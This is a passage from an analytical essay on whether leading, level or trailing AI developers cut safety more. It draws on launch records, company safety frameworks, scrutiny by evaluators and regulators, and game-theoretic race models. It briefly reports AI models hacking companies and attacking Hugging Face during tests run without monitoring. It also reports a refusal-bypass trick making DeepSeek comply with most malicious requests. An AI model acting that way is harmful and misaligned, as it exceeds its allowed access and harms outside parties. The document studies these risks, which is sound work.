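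OpenAI is known to have given up advertising revenue, but not to have cut safety work. It responded to a close rival by moving people and money to its main product, which is the extra effort that the escape-competition effect predicts. The card's date does not show whether OpenAI also tested GPT-5.2 for less time than it would have without competition from Google.

Anthropic both added and loosened protections around the launch of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Its evaluators thought the model might help novices build biological weapons, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post published that day. Anthropic therefore activated stricter safeguards for the first time, including filters on users' requests and the model's answers.

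But eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard that went with those safeguards, so that it no longer required protecting the model against sophisticated insiders. The company explained that people seeking biological weapons were more likely to get around the filters than to steal the model, and that few employees could steal it. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic still made the standard less demanding just as it began to apply.

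By 2026, some of the most serious lapses were happening before launch. Alan Chan of the research institute GovAI warned that models used inside AI companies may have had little safety testing (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). OpenAI had intentionally left safeguards off in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic acknowledged that when its models hacked three companies during tests, they were running without the monitoring used on public versions.

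Testers sometimes need to switch off safeguards to learn what a model can do, so doing this does not always mean cutting safety. The failure was switching them off without other protections strong enough to contain the models. Both companies were near the front, and both delayed training later in the year, but without similar information about laggards we cannot tell whether their positions made a difference.

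### The count

Six of the thirteen launches involved a documented or reported safety cut. Level developers made three of the cuts and laggards made the other three. The next table shows how the count changes under different assumptions.

| Cases counted | Level | Laggard | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six cuts, as first coded | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Every doubtful position coded as level | 5 | 1 | 0 |
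| Every doubtful position coded as laggard | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Only cuts to tests or reviews | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Only late or missing system cards | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Only GPT-4o and R1 have clear positions, and they fall on opposite sides. Someone who already believed either theory could therefore find five cases for it without misreporting any facts. Counting ChatGPT and the Bing chatbot as cuts too would give each side four. If City AM was right that OpenAI was ahead in April 2025, one of the level cases would count as a leader case instead.

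Even if we knew each developer's position for certain, six cases would be too few to show whether level developers or laggards cut safety more often. If level developers were responsible for two thirds of all cuts and laggards for the rest, a random sample of six would still split three to three about 22% of the time. These six are also not a random sample, because they attracted attention when something seemed wrong, and reporters learn more from some companies than from others. OpenAI accounts for five of the thirteen launches and two of the three cuts by level developers, so its own culture could explain much of the level developers' total.

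The launches with extra precautions came from a leader (GPT-4), a level developer (the first Claude) and a laggard (Kimi K3.1 Pro), so they don't favour one position. The table shows no cuts by the secure leader, but this is very weak evidence because only one launch could have counted. If OpenAI's unfulfilled computing promise were included, the secure leader would have one cut and one long test.

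### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In April 2025, the day before it launched o3, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework on how it may respond to rivals. The clause applies if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help novices make known biological weapons, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of danger.

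It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it must meet three conditions:

- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this.

OpenAI argues that a rival's unprotected model would raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce that risk. If criminals can already get dangerous help from one model, blocking the same help in another prevents less harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the clause as a response to possible changes among frontier developers, not as a change to current safeguards.

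The last condition prevents the mutual undercutting in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Suppose OpenAI's rules require safeguards worth 80 on some scale and a rival releases a model with safeguards worth 40. OpenAI and any other company with the same clause could go down to 41, but none could go below 40. The least careful developer therefore sets a floor for the rest, which is better than no floor but gives a reckless company some influence over everyone else's standards.

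The clause doesn't mention who is ahead. A laggard with a dangerously capable model could trigger it, and OpenAI could then loosen its safeguards even with a secure lead. It would do so because its own precautions had become less useful. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, a leader facing a reckless laggard hurries because it wants to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

Rivals' behaviour also counts in OpenAI's ordinary decisions. Under the framework, the company's safety advisers should consider the risk already created by other companies' models when they judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The three conditions don't apply to that judgement, so competitors could affect a launch without OpenAI using the clause.

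The same revision removed persuasion from the risks that the framework covers. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, described this as OpenAI no longer treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through other policies, and its explanation did not link the change to rivals. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

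### Anthropic's promise to wait if it is ahead

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with two lists: what it plans to do regardless of its rivals, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to follow the second list if its rivals don't.

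Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains promises that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model | To delay for as long as it needs to make a strong safety case, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong safety case | To match or exceed their reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
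| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay when it is level with a careless rival. The policy therefore resembles the equilibrium with pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader slows down until its rival catches up. It also fits the prediction that level developers are the most likely to cut safety.

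Anthropic's two promises to delay would rarely apply in practice. They cover only models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that had helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic would also need clear evidence about models that its competitors keep secret, and it acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack enough information. It has not promised to delay when it is unsure whether it leads.

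Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the change. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly. The safeguards it activated in 2025 had come at a reasonable cost, but some later ones might be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, it cites RAND's judgement that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

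The policy itself puts more weight on competition. It argues that if one company paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive made the same argument to *TIME*, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

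Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. The revision is therefore evidence of what a developer level with its rivals expects to do under pressure, and of its unwillingness to promise otherwise. It is not an example of a careless rival forcing a developer to launch something unsafe.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee giving personal views, argues that critics overestimate the change because earlier versions had always allowed Anthropic to revise them, and had stated that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post is right about what the old text permitted. But a company that has to rewrite its policy in public before breaking a promise faces greater consequences than one that never made the promise, so the old wording still gave some protection.

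In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might pause even when none of the three situations applied. In the current text, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, which leaves the decision to its own judgement.

Developers can relax safety rules for reasons unrelated to their rivals, so a relaxed rule is not by itself evidence of a race. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum time between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

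### A promise to stand aside

Under the "merge and assist" clause in its charter, OpenAI would stop competing with a company that came closer to building AGI safely, and help it instead. A developer that meant to keep such a promise would have very low enmity, because it would accept a rival winning safely.

Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, had pushed for the clause. It was his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019, according to Tech Brew's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation based partly on his notes. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger. Amodei co-founded and now runs Anthropic, a competitor, so his notes are not a neutral source. If they are accurate, OpenAI now needed the consent of an investor that wanted it to win before it could stand aside for a safer rival.

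## Whether leading and trailing developers are watched equally

The launch record contains only the safety cuts that somebody noticed. If reporters, regulators and testers watch leaders more closely than laggards, they will find a larger share of the leaders' cuts, and leaders will look worse relative to laggards than they should. Scrutiny also discourages cuts, because a developer has less reason to skip a test if outsiders will probably find out.

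Suppose a leader and a laggard each cut safety in ten launches. If outsiders discover six of the leader's cuts and two of the laggard's, the leader seems three times as careless, although both cut safety equally often.

The leader and the laggard would probably stop behaving identically. Suppose a developer loses 10 if it is caught cutting safety, and the time it saves by cutting is worth between 0 and 10, spread evenly across launches. A developer cuts safety whenever the saving exceeds the expected loss from being caught, which is 6 for the leader and 2 for the laggard. The table shows the results for 100 launches by each developer.

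| | Share of cuts that outsiders discover | Launches with a cut | Cuts the public knows about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 60% | 40 | 24 |
| Laggard | 20% | 80 | 16 |

The laggard now cuts safety twice as often, but the leader still has more known cuts. Under these assumptions, known cuts are highest when outsiders discover half of all cuts. A developer may have few known cuts because being watched makes it careful, or because hardly anyone is watching it.

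### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two leading companies received the closest scrutiny in 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026, in Ukrainian). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

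METR published one assessment in November, after the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public sees only part of the evidence even when an assessor gets this much access.

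OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Sam Altman promised employee-like access in September, and in November the company named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert human control, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

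Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say this falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, according to a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

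Some laggards may get more inspection too. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies agreed in September to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names them as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, so the accord includes developers that trail the leaders but none from China or Europe. The accord is voluntary, whereas the FRONTIER Act, proposed in the US House of Representatives, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators.

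Inspection deters a developer only if a bad result has consequences for it. In Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour. She wants rules that require companies to fix the problems testers find.

### Laws that apply above a certain size

American state laws concentrate on large developers. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, and a large frontier developer as one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that Illinois's SB 315 is the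 first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE Act, New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
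| SB 315, Illinois | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

Smaller frontier developers have some duties in California, such as publishing a report with each new model, but they do not have to publish a safety framework or summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

Revenue is a poor guide to a developer's position in the race. California counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a laggard inside a rich company, such as Meta's AI division, has the same duties as a leader. The laggards that escape these duties are small companies and those that train with little computing power. DeepSeek's V3, the model on which it built R1, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text). By the usual rule of thumb, that training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or a thirtieth of California's threshold.

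Newer models are larger, so some laggards may now exceed the computing-power threshold. But a laggard that copies a leader's methods, or trains on the answers of a leader's model, can catch up with much less computing power than the leader used. Such a threshold is especially likely to miss it.

### Governments and courts

The US government's pre-release scrutiny has focused mostly on the most capable American models. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). That month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, citing national security. OpenAI later faced similar restrictions on its Sol model, according to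 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

The US government has much less power over a Chinese company that posts its model online, but it can test the model afterwards. In September 2025, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. When testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. An American agency is not a neutral judge of a Chinese competitor, but other researchers can check the result because DeepSeek's weights are public.

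Chinese developers also answer to their government. The Future of Life Institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' leadership on safety. A regulator's private inspections might deter safety cuts without revealing any to outsiders, so a developer that looks unwatched from abroad may still have reason to be careful.

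Plaintiffs mostly sue developers with many users and a lot of money. OpenAI and Google have faced wrongful-death claims alleging that their chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm by users who later died by suicide. A chatbot with the same faults and a hundredth of the users would cause roughly a hundredth of the harm, and its developer might never be sued. The number of lawsuits is therefore weak evidence of which developer is most careless, but the threat of being sued gives a large developer more reason to be careful.

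### Scores by developer

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, graded nine companies in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded them in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The table shows the overall scores and the scores in two of the areas, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Developer | Overall grade | Score | Grade in winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Answered the institute's survey |
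|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F | D- | No |

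Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the best grades and are the closest to the front, but the laggards' lower grades may reflect less disclosure rather than less safety work. The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores, averaging 1.83, while the other four average 0.58. The institute acknowledges that it is difficult to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. It also can't verify what companies report about themselves or assess how much they spend on protecting their models from theft.

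xAI's F is also hard to explain as a result of trailing its rivals. In March 2026, xAI was level with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the Arena leaderboard, yet the four companies' safety scores range from 0.65 to 2.66.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. IBM, which is not competing to build the most capable model, scored 95. xAI and Midjourney, an image-generation company, each scored 14, among the lowest results since the index began, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that companies selling mainly to other businesses were considerably more transparent than the rest. A company's customers may therefore affect how much it discloses more than its position in the race does.

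Some companies that aren't laggards also leave transparency reporting to others. OpenAI, Google and Meta submitted their own reports to the transparency index, but Stanford's team had to prepare the reports for Anthropic, DeepSeek, xAI and three others, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*.

### Whether laggards escape notice

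Some laggards are missing from these comparisons. The Future of Life Institute chose companies for its index mainly by their rank on a capability leaderboard in April 2026, and Moonshot was not among them. By the autumn, Moonshot had one of the best open-weight models, but the index has no grade to compare with the company's own account of its safety work.

Even when experts grade laggards, their criticism can be less specific. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its internal safety advisers, which reviewers could know about because OpenAI had disclosed it. The institute gave Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek three identically worded recommendations: to publish a safety framework, to do more than defer to regulators, and to set up a whistleblower policy.

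Still, trailing developers have drawn plenty of bad publicity. Kulp's *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025) named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI in its headline for receiving some of the worst grades in the index's previous edition. In the summer edition, the institute listed no progress for xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) instead led with the safety commitments that the largest companies had weakened. Two headlines can't establish who gets more coverage overall, but they suggest that the press criticises laggards for lacking safety measures and leaders for weakening their commitments.

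Releasing a model's weights also exposes a laggard to unusually thorough testing. Outsiders can retrain the model and probe it for months without asking the developer, but they can usually test a closed model only through the service its developer offers.

But such tests examine only the finished model. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model could not have caught problems such as the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings. Someone who downloads a model can test how well it refuses harmful requests, but can't learn whether the developer shortened its tests or left its internal systems poorly protected.

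### How disclosure can make a developer look worse

Critics can find more faults in a developer that publishes more. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR judged that part of a risk report by Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion. A company that publishes no risk report can't receive such a verdict. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning pledges to pause, a criticism that can't apply to a company that never made such a pledge.

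Scorecards reward the same openness, because graders give little credit for safety work they can't see. Disclosure can therefore improve a developer's grade while adding to its list of known faults. Anthropic has the highest score in the AI Safety Index and has also acknowledged that its models hacked three companies during tests. Laggards might look the most careless when developers are compared by grades, and leaders might look worse when admitted failures are counted, because both measures could be reflecting how much each developer discloses.

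Developers may be less willing to admit a fault if customers would then switch to a rival that keeps quiet about the same fault. The honest developer would lose sales without anyone becoming safer. The loss is probably greatest when the two developers are level, because customers can then switch without giving up much performance.

### Rereading the launch record

Uneven scrutiny hardly affects the count of late or missing system cards, because anyone can notice when a card is late or missing. In the first coding, two such cases came from level developers and two from laggards. This is the fairest comparison we can make from the record.

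Cuts to tests and reviews are harder to see. Level developers made two of the three known cuts and a laggard made one, and all three became public through press reports on OpenAI or Google. Even if DeepSeek skipped every safety test on R1, the record would show only a missing system card. The count therefore probably misses more cuts by laggards than by level developers.

Nobody knows how far the true split between level developers and laggards differs from the known one. Each group has three launches with a known safety cut, counting GPT-4o in both because it had rushed tests and a late system card. If outsiders discovered 60% of the launches in which level developers cut safety and 20% of those in which laggards did, as in the example at the start of this section, the true numbers would be about five for level developers and fifteen for laggards. If the discovery rates were the same, the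 true split would also be even.

Comparing two independent searches for safety cuts could show what share of each developer's cuts gets found. Suppose reporters find six cuts by a leader, auditors find five, and three cuts appear on both lists. The reporters found 60% of the auditors' cuts, which suggests that their six are about 60% of all the leader's cuts, or about ten in total. Now suppose reporters find two cuts by a laggard, auditors find five, and one appears on both lists. The reporters found only 20% of the auditors' cuts, so the laggard's total is also about ten. Estimates from such small numbers would be very rough, and the method fails if the auditors mostly follow up what the reporters found.

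The auditors would need to examine launches chosen at random, with equal effort for leaders and laggards. They would also need the start and end dates of each safety test, and a record of any test the developer planned but did not run. Illinois's audits may supply some of this information from 2028, but only for large developers, so they could make the public evidence more lopsided.

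## How information and agreements work at different gaps

If the danger of a race depends on the gap between developers, a remedy that works for level rivals may do nothing about a distant laggard. Most models that compare remedies describe two rival countries, so they apply only loosely to companies.

### What rivals learn about the gap

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, the journal version of *Information Hazards*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that letting each state see the other's capability makes a race safer if the states turn out to be far apart, but leads them to cut safety if they turn out to be close.

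Decisiveness, *m*, determines which effect is larger. It is high when luck matters little. Suppose two level rivals are both completely safe and one cuts its safety by a tenth. If *m* is 2, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55%, which is not worth a 10% risk of disaster. If *m* is 20, its chance rises to 88%. Decisive races are more dangerous because the same cut in safety raises the chance of winning by much more.

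Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities can be more dangerous than private knowledge, but they modelled a race without luck. In the main example given by Emery-Xu and colleagues, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is safer if luck matters enough (*m* below 6). When *m* is 6, a level rival that cuts safety by a tenth raises its chance of winning to about 65%. As luck increases, rivals who know they are level quickly become less willing to cut safety. Luck has less effect on a weak state that doesn't know its rival's capability, and such states cause much of the danger when capabilities are private.

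Decisiveness probably rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed and the American government was spending heavily. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that disclosing capabilities helps early in a race, when it stops weak laggards from cutting safety, but does harm near the end. They also warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can make states cut safety for an advantage that doesn't exist.

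They illustrate the model with four historical cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | American and Soviet long-range missiles: high risk |
| Capabilities public | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The missile case is not very convincing, because the United States built most of its missiles after learning that it was not behind. It supposedly hurried because it believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. But by 1961 it knew that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and it went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965.

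The model also leaves out an important benefit of disclosure, because its states choose their safety levels only once and so cannot use what they learn to reward restraint or punish cheating. When developers can respond to each other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make mutual pacing harder to sustain.

### A pact that holds only at some gaps

Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the laggard stops its own research and the leader shares older discoveries in return. Research costs money and can cause accidents that harm both states. Each discovery brings some immediate benefit and has a small chance of being transformative AI, in which case the state that made it wins the race. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it shares one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the pact, both race from then on.

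The leader is then certain to win, the laggard gets knowledge for free, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. In one example, each discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative AI, and losing the race costs four times as much as winning it brings. The pact works at only one gap:

| Gap, in discoveries | Leader | Laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would share | Would rather race | Race |
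| 2 | Would share | Would stop | Pact |
| 3 or more | Would rather race | Would stop | Race |

A laggard one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. A leader three discoveries ahead will probably win anyway, so it has little reason to concede anything.

The result also depends on how valuable ordinary discoveries are. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stops with or without a pact. If they are worth a lot, both states race no matter how large the gap is.

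Making defeat less painful can make the pact impossible by removing the leader's reason to agree to it. In this example, if losing is only as bad as winning is good, the leader prefers to race at every gap. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, making defeat less painful leads rivals to take more care.

Paying the laggard to stop would be simpler, but the gap would grow with each discovery until the leader no longer needed to pay. A laggard that foresaw this might refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to rejoin the race. For some values in the model, the pact holds even if the leader cannot detect secret research, or if the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered.

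Stafford and Trager compare the pact to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The countries that objected to an early draft of the treaty included several that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade, so they were close enough to bargain. The comparison is disputed. Dane Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite, argues that the United States had not committed to helping states that gave up nuclear weapons. Some studies also find that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons.

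That problem could be worse in AI, because knowledge that improves an ordinary model may also help a laggard build a dangerous one. Stafford and Trager draw no firm policy conclusions. Their model includes only the two states' gains and losses, and they accept that a complete ban on some research might be better for humanity.

### When each side would stop

Roussel and colleagues ask when two states would accept a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically useful thinking. As described earlier, each state either pauses safely or races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. The outcome depends on four other numbers:

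- the capability gap;
- the winner's advantage, *W*, or how much worse a safe loss is than a safe win;
- the cost of a catastrophe, *C*, relative to the value of a safe win;
- technological uncertainty, *σ*, which makes the result depend more on luck.

Suppose a safe loss is worth nothing (*W* = 1) and *σ* is 0.1. With a gap of 0.3, the leader would win 95% of the time if both states made the same choice. The table uses the paper's formulas to show how bad a catastrophe must be before each state prefers to pause.

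| | If its rival pauses | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level state | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader with a gap of 0.3 | Pauses at any cost | Pauses at any cost |
| Laggard with a gap of 0.3 | 3.9 | 17.8 |

For example, suppose *C* is 2 and the leader pauses. If the laggard pauses too, it wins 4.7% of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.047. If it races, it wins 18% of the time and each win is worth an average of 0.85 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55, so its expected payoff is 0.10 and it chooses to race. If *C* were 5, each win from racing would be worth an average of only 0.10. The expected payoff from racing would then be about 0.02, and the laggard would pause.

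A smaller advantage for the winner makes stopping easier. If *W* is 0.7 and the rival pauses, the laggard stops once *C* reaches 2.5, and a level state stops at 0.8.

Critics object that a country that stops will lose the race. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a unilateral American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In this model, the objection is much stronger for level rivals than for a clear leader. If a level state stops alone, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%, while the chance for a leader with a gap of 0.3 falls only from 95% to 82%.

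Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because experts, the public and governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. Such fear is weak evidence that any government considers a catastrophe bad enough to stop developing superintelligence. The researchers also acknowledge that real states can change their minds, have more than two options and might continue development after losing the race.

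### How long an agreement can last

Even if both sides want to stop, each must be able to respond if the other cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that freeze their AI capabilities while their computing power keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country could advance in secret, so its rival has less time to react.

In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country and cheating successfully is worth 3.2. If the rival catches the cheating in time, the race resumes, which is worth 1.0. A country therefore gains nothing by cheating if the chance of getting caught in time is at least 32%. When there is less time to react, the countries must spend more on monitoring to reach 32%, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

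| The two countries | Time to react at the start | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Rival six months behind, 81% of its progress from copying | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| Rival six months behind, 41% from copying | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| Rival six months behind, with equal computing power and no copying | 4.4 months | Never starts |
| Level, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 months | 12.4 |
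| Level, and a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 months | Never starts |

A rival that mostly copies slows down as it approaches a leader that has stopped, because there is less left to copy. A rival that relies on its own research doesn't slow down this way, so an agreement with it needs more monitoring and ends sooner. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement in the first row could hold much longer, until month 31.8. These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, so they are not forecasts.

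### Widening or narrowing the gap

People who favour a large lead argue that it gives the leader time to be careful. Gan's model supports them if the leader uses that time. When both countries race at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader instead pauses for 12 months, the longest it can without losing its lead, the chance falls to 29%.

Better security could slow the spread of the leader's ideas. If it halved the rate of copying, the leader could pause for about 15 months and the risk would fall to 18%. If the leader still paused for only 12 months, the risk would fall only to 25%. Export controls on chips might slow the follower's own research. If they cut its speed by a quarter, the risk would fall to 24%. Gan does not model what these measures would cost or whether they are feasible.

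A wider gap can also raise the risk. The next table uses the moratorium model with *W* and *σ* unchanged, and compares level states with a leader and laggard separated by a gap of 0.3.

| Cost of catastrophe | Risk when level | Risk with a gap of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0% or 15% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 0% or 15% | 0% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

When the cost is 1, level states both race, and the risk is 15%. Export controls that opened this gap would cut the risk to 2.7%, because the leader would pause and the only danger would come from the laggard's 18% chance of winning. When the cost is 2, level states might both pause if they trusted each other. If they did, the same controls would raise the risk from zero to 2.7%, because the state that fell behind would start to race. The bitter laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed* is a more extreme case.

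Mergers can widen or narrow the gap between the leader and its next rival. If three developers have capabilities of 10, 9 and 6, a merger between the first two widens the gap from 1 to at least 4. A merger between the second and third could create a company level with the leader. AI companies also overtake each other so often that a measure aimed at a laggard might take effect after that company has taken the lead.

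Sharing technology narrows the gap, so its effects are the reverse of those in the table. It would raise the risk if the states then raced, but could remove it if they trusted each other enough to pause.

A rule that slows only the leader also narrows the gap. In Gan's model, a limit on monthly risk lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65% when there is no rival. When a rival is racing, the same limit raises the total risk from 80% to 97%, because the rival catches up at a point when both countries' systems are highly capable and dangerous.

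Publishing a model's weights mostly helps developers that are further behind. If the leader publishes its best model, rivals can catch up quickly. Today's best open-weight models come from laggards and are weaker than the leader's, so releasing them does less to close the gap between the leader and its closest rivals.

Open releases also affect the gap between defenders and attackers of computer systems. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) argues that giving both groups the same model at the same time favours attackers, because defenders have to build and test a fix while attackers only need a working exploit. A developer that publishes its weights on launch day gives defenders no head start. Giving defenders the model first would protect them, and the paper finds that developers would choose to do this in 80–95% of its simulated cases, though those cases were based on estimates from language models.
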